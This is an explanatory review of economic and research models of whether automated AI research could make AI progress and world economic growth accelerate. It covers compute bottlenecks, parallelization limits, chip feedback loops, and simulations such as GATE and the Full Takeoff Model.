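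Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, but that the feedback loop is getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a large change between the first and the last, and they expect each further point to help research more than earlier ones did. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also think the newest systems are approaching the threshold.

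At 9 percent per point, the three elasticities multiply to a little under 0.6, which is below the threshold. If they stayed constant while staff and compute kept growing at their current rates, the loop would still eventually more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, which would then hold steady at the higher rate.

### How well AI does AI research

At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If people's time were the only limit on research, handing 26 percent of their work to AI would let them get 35 percent more done in the same time. The actual effect on research speed could be larger if AI also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if it takes over the least important tasks.

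AI's judgement about research has improved too. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. In April 2026, its best model made the better decision 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

METR directly tested whether spending more on AI agents produces more research progress. In the experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Interviews with the volunteers suggested that a 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Manish Shetty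 compare this to picking apples, with agents quickly taking all the fruit they can reach.

In the equation, λ for these agents starts high and then falls towards zero. Ten times as many agents would add very little, so adding agents could not by itself make the loop accelerate. More capable agents might get further before they stopped, which is a reason to think gains in ability matter more than gains in efficiency. The result comes from a single run on one task, so it can't show how fast the limit is rising.

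Inventing a new method may be harder for AI than improving an existing program. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will keep finding improvements that raise test scores but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for AI to learn efficiently in new surroundings. Chan and colleagues describe an early result that points the other way, though it is still far from a breakthrough. An automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference.

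Company-wide figures look more favourable to acceleration. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research, because more code is not the same as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who saw a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

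Forecasters were far more cautious in August 2025, when METR asked about acceleration itself. Experts put the chance that the combined growth rate of compute and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and people with a strong forecasting record put it at 8 percent. Much of the newer evidence would probably have raised those estimates, but the two forecasts are about different things. AI that replaced every researcher in 2028 would greatly speed up progress at first, but progress would still slow down afterwards if β were greater than λ.

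## What could hold back automated AI research?

In the equation for the software feedback loop, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Real research may not work that way, because AI researchers could run short of chips for experiments, still need people for some tasks, or repeat one another's work. Each new model also takes time to train. Some of these limits would only slow AI progress, while others could stop it from accelerating.

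### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually have to test ideas for better training methods by training models, which takes chips. The number of chips is fixed in the software feedback loop, so a growing AI workforce would have to share them. Extra researchers could still help if they chose experiments more carefully or learned as much from smaller ones, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for chips.

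Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds this elasticity to the ideas production function. The table shows an example where labour and compute have equal weight, and the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research effort | AI progress keeps accelerating if |
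|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold, which is the maximum | β is below 0 |
| 1 | 32-fold | λ/2 is greater than β |
| 2 | 266-fold | λ is greater than β |

With an elasticity above 1, the condition is the same as in the basic loop. With an elasticity of exactly 1, it also depends on the weight of compute, which is why Ho and Whitfill would divide their estimates by three. With an elasticity below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, so AI progress would jump when AI took over research, then slow down as improvements got harder to find. Progress could keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

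Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a developer that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per employee. They inferred the elasticity from the size of that response and got 2.58, so compute and labour appeared to be strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

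A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a developer responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Because 100 is 10 squared, the elasticity is 2. Now suppose the largest models also need 100 times as much compute. The developer can then run only as many full-size experiments per employee as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to wages. The mix of experiments and staff stays the same despite the tenfold price increase, so the elasticity is zero.

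The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But some improvements help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If past software progress depended on growing compute in this way, estimates of the return to research are too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

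Developers would also have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a developer could run 1,000 times as many tests with the same computing power, but adding more AI researchers still wouldn't allow more tests than that.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which probably pulls the second estimate towards zero. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill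 agreed that the elasticity might change over time, which is a problem for both estimates.

If compute turns out to be the limit, AI progress would continue because developers keep buying chips, but its pace would depend on the supply of chips instead of the number of AI researchers.

### Research tasks that AI cannot do

AI might also remain poor at some parts of research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much faster research would go if AI did the rest. His answer depends on the share of tasks that AI and other machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how severely the slowest tasks hold back the project. This last factor is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks, which he sets at 0.5 in his main examples.

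In one example, laboratories spend two thirds of their budgets on people and one third on machines. AI then takes over 90 percent of the work that people do, and machines become infinitely productive at all their tasks. The work left to people accounted for one fifteenth of the original budget (10 percent of two thirds). With an elasticity of 0.5, research goes 15 squared, or 225, times as fast for the same total spending. If AI took over only 25 percent of people's work, the rest would account for half of the original budget, and research would go only four times as fast.

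The next table applies his formula to more cases. It assumes that machines perform half of all research tasks at the start.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
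| All | 22 | 225 | no limit |

In this model, making AI more intelligent achieves little unless it can do most of the work. AI cannot produce a tenfold speed-up until it takes over about half of people's tasks, however well it does them. The gains would be even smaller in fields that rely on telescopes or particle accelerators, which better software cannot replace. Benjamin Jones thinks software design could speed up enormously because nearly all of it is thinking. AI research needs few physical instruments, but it needs compute for experiments.

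His main evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 is an earlier study of hundreds of fields of science and technology, where the typical value was about 0.5. The study compared teams of people, so the value might differ when machines do part of the work. He also draws on his own field, economics. A computer can finish in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

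However, people's share of the work can shrink. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum speed-up quadruples each time that share halves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that AI progress can therefore accelerate even if AI never takes over every task, provided that people's share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough for the same chips to run a rapidly growing AI workforce. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

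Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast people's share of research work is shrinking. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as the tasks in METR's collection. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Even after he removes the horizon growth that came from extra compute, people's share shrinks more than three times as fast as acceleration requires. Efficiency is the tighter constraint, because its return is 1.07, only slightly above the threshold of 1.

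When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. Slow progress on human tasks was the only obstacle in 7 percent, and slow progress in efficiency was the only one in 37 percent. He does not regard the 49 percent as a probability, and the simulations leave out compute for experiments. They may also overstate how easily human tasks can be eliminated, because choosing a research direction is much messier than METR's tasks. If even a small set of such messy tasks still required humans, AI progress could become many times faster but could not keep accelerating.

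### How many researchers can work at once

More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by building a copy of its factory, but a second research team that copied the first would add almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's discovery.

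The exponent λ in the ideas production function already allows for some duplication of research effort. With λ at 0.5, making progress 1,000 times as fast takes a million times as many researchers. But the equation still permits any rate of progress, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

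Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort, by people or AI, can be productive at once. Better tools raise this ceiling. For example, an accurate factory simulator would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates AI agents lets a project use more of them. He calls such tools parallelization technology.

AI progress then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the earlier example with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, efficiency started out tripling every year and reached infinity after 1.8 years. That remains true if the ceiling rises as fast as efficiency, and so as fast as the number of AI researchers. If the ceiling limits research from the start and rises by only 0.75 percent for each 1 percent gain in efficiency, efficiency takes 3.6 years to reach infinity. If the ceiling rises by only 0.5 percent, efficiency keeps tripling every year but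 never accelerates, so there is no explosion.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, many of the computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but cannot make each one finish sooner. Speeding up a single experiment takes faster chips or other new technology. Second, a million AI researchers would have to make different plans and learn from one another's results.

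AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Replacing people with AI could therefore raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones.

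Almost nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. METR's agents soon stalled on NanoGPT, but they may have run out of improvements they could find rather than hit the ceiling. To tell these explanations apart, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. In the past, a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing up their work, and AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

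### How long each round of improvement takes

An improvement to AI can speed up further AI development only once it is finished and in use. Ord calls this delay the generation time. It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around it, months for a better way to train models, or decades for a new way to make chips. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can currently take three months or more.

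The equations for the software feedback loop treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. If capability, A, starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² every three months, it reaches infinity after three months. If developers instead have to complete a three-month round before they can use any of the gain, and each round adds A², then A is 2 after three months and 6 after six months, and it stays finite after any number of rounds.

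| Time | Capability |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 |
| 9 months | 42 |
| 12 months | 1,806 |
| 15 months | about 3.3 million |
| 18 months | about 11 trillion |

Growth is still extremely fast, and its percentage rate keeps rising. But any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, and each adds a finite amount, however large. Capability therefore cannot reach infinity at a finite date, which rules out hyperbolic growth. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a day.

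Hyperbolic growth requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds that keep halving in length do this, like the doublings in Solomonoff's example. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, continuing as 12 divided by the round number, shrink too slowly, so their total length grows without limit. Ord shows that the size of each gain matters surprisingly little, since adding the same amount every round is enough to reach infinity if the rounds shrink fast enough.

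The number of digits in the table roughly doubles with each round. Growth of this kind lies between exponential and hyperbolic, and it can also occur without separate rounds. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate of A is log A, so it rises as A rises. But log A grows exponentially, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. If log A doubled every year, A could go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, and so on. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, in proportion to log A.

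In a continuous equation, growth that accelerates without reaching infinity in finite time is a narrow special case, and even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would rule it out. Ord argues that it becomes the normal form of accelerating growth once the equation includes the time each round of improvement takes. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third would therefore show that AI progress was accelerating, but not that it would reach infinity in finite time.

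Progress can accelerate despite a minimum round time if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If every three-month round doubled capability, growth would hold steady at 16-fold a year. Ord thinks it plausible that AI progress would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off as the possible improvements ran out.

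Developers can shorten the rounds by continuing to improve a model after its main training run and by training more efficiently, which lets them reach the same capability sooner. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much either method could help. Even without further acceleration, research at ten times the human pace would achieve in one year what would take humans a decade.

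## How much automation would make the whole economy's growth accelerate?

Research at ten times the human pace would transform the AI industry but might barely affect the rest of the economy. Whether economic output accelerates along with AI depends on which abilities improve and how much of the resulting income goes back into chips and research.

### When AI gets better mainly at AI research

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output. The software feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress does not include broad capability.

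Output can also accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep raising broad capability. The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. In this invented example, efficiency grows faster every year while the pass-through halves.

| Year | Rise in algorithmic efficiency | Pass-through | Rise in broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 0.5 | 41% |
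| 2 | 4-fold | 0.25 | 41% |
| 3 | 8-fold | 0.125 | 30% |
| 4 | 16-fold | 0.0625 | 19% |

After four years, efficiency has risen 1,024-fold but broad capability only about threefold. The stronger the research loop, the faster the pass-through can fall without stopping broad capability from accelerating. Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises yearly progress in efficiency by 1.3 percent, which is 0.3 percentage points above the threshold for acceleration. Broad capability then accelerates only if the pass-through falls by less than 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in efficiency.

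A shortage of data might lower the pass-through. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and ordinary scaling may be enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, but perhaps not at practical work that leaves few records to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and discoveries in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

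The line between the two is less clear than it is in the model. Software development is easy to check and worth a lot of money, so a narrow acceleration would still have some effect on output. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which could quickly make AI better at everything else.

### How AI pays for more AI

Higher output can speed up AI progress even if algorithms improve slowly. More capable AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips, and developers use those chips to train even more capable AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, output can mean either GDP or a single AI company's revenue. This feedback loop already operates at the company level, though investors still provide most of the money that AI developers spend.

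A company can take a larger share of the world's chips and savings, but the whole economy has no larger pool to draw on. If AI does not raise output much, investment in compute must eventually slow, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP.

The money can pay for better chips or for more of them. Forethought treats these as separate loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the chips and the factories that make them.

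Each loop's return is the number of times its output doubles when its inputs double. As with software, the loop accelerates if its return is above 1. For chip technology, Forethought starts from an estimate that each doubling of research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. It lowers this to 3 because human thinking is only part of what chip research needs, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI. Finally, it lowers the figure to about 4 because improvements get harder to find.

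The return for chip production is closer to 1. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives a return of exactly 1, and any improvement in robot design raises it further. Yet Forethought gives chip production an 80 percent chance of producing accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology. The estimated return for chip technology is higher but less secure, because experts warn that today's chips are approaching physical limits.

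These probabilities assume that AI does all the relevant work and that nobody deliberately slows it down. Because the loops' returns add up when they operate together, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 percent for all three loops.

### The condition for accelerating growth

AI will probably take over part of the work in many fields before it takes over all the work in any of them. Davidson and colleagues calculate how much partial automation would be enough to make economic growth accelerate. They call growth "explosive" if it is accelerating, even if the economy is growing by much less than 30 percent a year.

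The model has an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. It can be applied to four sectors. One produces goods and services, and the other three do software research, chip research, and general research. Better software and better chips each increase the number of AI workers that a given sum can pay for, and those workers can do research in any sector. General research makes the rest of the economy more productive, which raises output and provides more money to buy chips.

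Suppose the number of AI workers grows by 10 percent a year, and they do 20 percent of chip research. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 1, chip research effort rises by 2 percent a year. With β at 0.2 for chips, that is enough to keep chips improving by 10 percent a year. The better chips can run 10 percent more AI workers each year, so the growth sustains itself. If AI did more than 20 percent of the work, growth would accelerate.

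The same reasoning applies to each sector. In software research, an automated share of 20 percent and a β of 1 would make efficiency grow by only 2 percent a year. In the production of goods and services, the same share would eventually raise output, and so spending on chips, by 2 percent a year. Adding up the contributions gives the condition for accelerating growth:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(β_G × labour share) > 1

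Each f is the share of the work that AI does in production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or general research (G). The general research term has the labour share in its denominator because better technology also leads to more machines. In the Solow model, if labour receives 60 percent of income, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.7 percent.

Bloom and colleagues found a β of 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the American economy. The next table uses those values and a β of 1 for software, which is near the middle of the estimates.

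| Sector | β | Contribution if AI does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | none | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| Total | | 7.54 |

If AI did the same share of the work in every sector, growth would accelerate once that share passed 1/7.54, or about 13 percent. If AI worked only on software and chip research, it would have to do about 17 percent of each, and if it worked only on chip research, it would have to do 20 percent. Automating all of general research would not be enough by itself. Automating all of production and nothing else would bring the sum to exactly 1, which gives an AK economy that can grow very fast but at a steady rate.

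Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors. The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The values in the table give a sum of 1.33 for this economy.

Crossing the threshold would not always have such dramatic effects. Suppose a quantity follows Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1.1. If it initially grows by 3 percent a year, as world output does, its growth rate takes about 170 years to double. If it initially grows 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI computing power has on average since 2022, the doubling takes just over four years. Much of the simulation's speed therefore comes from the trends it starts from.

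### How much rests on chips

Chip research provides two thirds of the total in the table but is a tiny part of the economy. The world spent less than $100 billion on it in 2023, according to a report for Open Philanthropy. In the model, automating a fifth of that work, worth less than $20 billion a year, could make the whole world economy accelerate. Automating 13 percent of work everywhere would be a far greater change, since the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and 13 percent of that is $6.5 trillion.

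If the β for chips is too low, the thresholds rise quickly.

| β for chips | Same share in every sector | Software and chip research | Chip research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.33 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

There are two good reasons to take the low value seriously. Moore's law has one of the longest records of any technology, and the Open Philanthropy report again found about five doublings for each doubling of total research spending when it fitted a model to computing power per dollar instead of transistors per chip.

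Both estimates come from the history of one industry, however, so they are not independent. They also attribute all progress to research, although chip designers have relied on better machines, materials and factories too. Forethought's first adjustment, from 5 to 3, corresponds to the second row of the table. Chip research also takes effect more slowly than in the equation, because manufacturers often have to upgrade or build a factory before they can produce a new design.

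It is harder to know whether past returns would hold at a much larger scale. The industry's total research spending had recently grown by only about 5 percent a year, far more slowly than an AI workforce could grow. Physical limits could also slow progress long before engineers reached them. Epoch AI's growth model allows for this by reducing chip progress as performance approaches a maximum. If performance could still rise 10,000-fold, then after a 100-fold rise the same research effort would produce half the percentage improvement it would without the limit. A formula with a constant β omits this slowdown, so it is a better guide to whether growth would begin to accelerate than to how far the acceleration could go.

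The six-year simulation depends more on software than on chips, because in it AI does all the software research. With software's β at 1, software research alone contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so any automation elsewhere pushes the sum over the threshold. If β for software were 1.5, which is well within the range of estimates, the sum would be 0.99 and growth would not accelerate.

The assumption about how easily tasks can substitute for one another may matter most. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, extra AI workers remain useful however many there are. If AI did 20 percent of chip research, a thousand times as many AI workers would raise research effort fourfold, and a million times as many would raise it 16-fold. With an elasticity of about 0.67, which the Open Philanthropy report uses, even unlimited AI workers could only about double research effort. Growth would then keep accelerating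 only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

So if tasks are complements, the thresholds are lower bounds on how much automation would be needed. They are also hard to compare with current figures. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI did 26 percent of its research and development work, but it counted work that AI completed under human supervision, whereas f in the formula measures how strongly research effort responds to having more AI workers. If the 26 percent did measure f and held for software research everywhere, it would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and AI would also have to do 15 percent of chip research to reach the threshold.

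### Two simulations of the whole economy

Two larger models simulate when the economy would reach the threshold and how output would change before then, neither of which a formula for the threshold provides. Both models link the compute used to train AI to the tasks it can do. The Open Philanthropy report, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), introduced the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI followed with *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model.

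| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What determines investment | Growth rates that Davidson assumes | A planner who maximises the value of people's consumption |
| How AI speeds up AI research | AI takes over research tasks | AI raises output, which pays for more research |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Productivity outside AI | Rises at an unchanged rate | Constant |
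| Effect on output | 2 to 8 times as high with half of tasks automated | Growth above 20 percent a year with 30 percent of tasks automated |

Davidson tries to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He counts better algorithms as extra compute. His central guess is that training AI that can do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI that can do 20 percent of them would take a ten-thousandth as many. The result depends mostly on the size of this gap, which he thinks could be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold. His evidence, which he describes as weak, includes the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the relation between brain size and intelligence.

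In the model, investors "wake up" when AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks. Spending then grows by 17 percent a year on chip research and 25 percent a year on software research, while developers devote a growing share of the world's chips to their largest training runs. Crossing the gap would take about 12 years without AI's contributions to research and output, but takes five with them. When Davidson allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median fell to about three years, with a one in ten chance of less than ten months and a one in ten chance of more than 12 years.

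Some of these inputs already look too low. Davidson assumed software efficiency was doubling every two and a half years, but recent estimates put its growth at 2.5-fold to threefold a year. In a simplified version of his calculation, compute adjusted for efficiency grows about fivefold a year after investors recognize AI's potential. It has lately grown about fifteenfold a year, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms. At that rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years without any help from AI, though they could not sustain that pace once they held most of the world's chips.

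In the model, automation raises output in two ways. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up. If AI workers also greatly outnumber the people they replaced, output can rise by up to another factor of four before the tasks people still do limit any further gain. Automating 20 percent of tasks raises output by 25 to 95 percent, and automating 75 percent multiplies it by 4 to 64.

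Even the smallest of these gains would mean explosive growth if it arrived on Davidson's median schedule. Output that rose from 1.25 times today's level to four times in three years would grow by 47 percent a year. But the three years describe what AI could do if enough copies were available and firms were willing to reorganise their work within a year. The model ignores delays in putting new systems to use, so output could lag well behind. The model also assigns some tasks to machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines would raise output only about sixfold.

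GATE uses a more standard economic method. It calculates how much a planner would invest in chips, research and other capital to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, rather than assuming how fast investment grows. Each chip costs more when the stock expands quickly, and heat limits the total amount of computing. AI automates no further tasks until its training compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until none are left.

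Growth rises sharply long before AI has automated every task. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the model's default simulation, in which output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. This surprised Potlogea and Ho, who helped to develop the model and had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more.

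The model's dates are much less believable. Under its default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by the figure. Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but valued the model as "a starting point to argue about".

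That forecast depends on far more investment than actually happened. GATE's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because automating all labour would be worth up to $50 trillion a year. Actual capital spending on AI was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. It is at least as much evidence against the model, because real investors, unlike the planner, don't know exactly how much compute full automation will take.

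Epoch AI added three optional settings to make the model's projections more conservative. One reduces the return that developers expect from research, to account for benefits that go to others. Another makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The last prevents workers who lose their jobs to AI from moving to other tasks. The first two together cut AI investment in 2025 from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still far above the real figure. With all three on, output grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive only around full automation.

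This result is more useful because some of the strongest objections to the default version don't apply to it. It still depends on tasks, including physical ones, becoming easier to automate as compute grows, since GATE doesn't model robots separately. It also leaves out the cost and scarcity of training data.

In other ways GATE is conservative. It holds TFP constant, so AI scientists cannot improve medicine, materials or farming. Letting TFP rise with research would often have produced hyperbolic growth, and the planner's calculation breaks down when future consumption is infinite. Models in which research doesn't raise TFP usually predict that growth levels off once machines do everything. GATE also assumes that software research takes money instead of AI workers, so software can improve very quickly only if the economy grows very quickly. Potlogea and Ho calculate that for software efficiency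 to rise by several orders of magnitude in one year, the model's world output would have to grow by more than 1,000 percent.

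## Why might very capable AI raise output only slowly?

GATE's simulated economy grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of the tasks people do today. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts from an economy where machines already do about 80 percent of the tasks that people once did. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in its simulation reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The 30 and 80 percent figures count different tasks, but the models also differ in how much the remaining human work limits output and how quickly machines take it over.

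### Why cheap tasks lose their influence on growth

Output growth is the sum of each task's growth, weighted by the task's share of spending. Doing 1 percent more of a task raises output by half a percent if the task takes half of all spending, but by only a hundredth of a percent if it takes 1 percent. This share serves as the elasticity ε that connects capability to output. When tasks are complements, a task's share shrinks as the task gets cheaper.

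The table shows an imaginary economy that starts by spending half its income on computing and half on care. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and the amount of care never changes.

| Amount of computing | Output | Computing's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% |

The first tenfold rise in computing increases output by 82 percent, the second by 9 percent and the third by less than 1 percent. After that, the economy would hardly grow even if computing kept increasing tenfold every year.

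The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, yet their share of GDP fell, while services that improved slowly took a growing share. Economists call it Baumol's cost disease because these services keep getting more expensive. Even if a nurse looks after the same number of patients as nurses did in 1970, hospitals have to pay a wage that competes with what a modern factory pays.

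Automation works against this, because each task that machines take over from people adds to the machines' share of spending. Even if the two effects cancel out, as they roughly did in the twentieth-century United States, growth need not be steady. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, output growth rises for 150 years while technology improves by 2 percent a year and machines take over new tasks just fast enough to keep capital's share constant.

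Weak links also exist within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. When AI takes over three quarters of a job, the rest can become more valuable, but wages fall if AI takes over the whole job, as he expects for Uber drivers.

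### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

Jones and Tonetti use an extreme case to show how much weak links matter. They ask how much output would rise if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Let V be the amount of work done on those tasks and U the amount done on all others. Output is

Y^ρ = aU^ρ + bV^ρ, with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where a and b are the weights of the two groups. If the AI tasks take a share s of spending today, then bV^ρ makes up a share s of Y^ρ, and aU^ρ makes up the rest, (1−s)Y^ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so V^ρ falls to zero as V goes to infinity. Only the other tasks still limit output, and the new level, Y′, is given by

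Y′^ρ = (1−s) Y^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Workers receive about two thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer.

| σ | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work | Same, if freed resources move to other tasks |
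|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

The last column relaxes their assumption that the amount of other work stays fixed, as if everyone whose job AI took over stopped working. If these people moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the formula's exponent would be 1/(1−σ) instead of σ/(1−σ). Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks relies on this larger exponent. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, and extra electricians need tools, so the gain would probably start near the smaller figure and move towards the larger one over the years.

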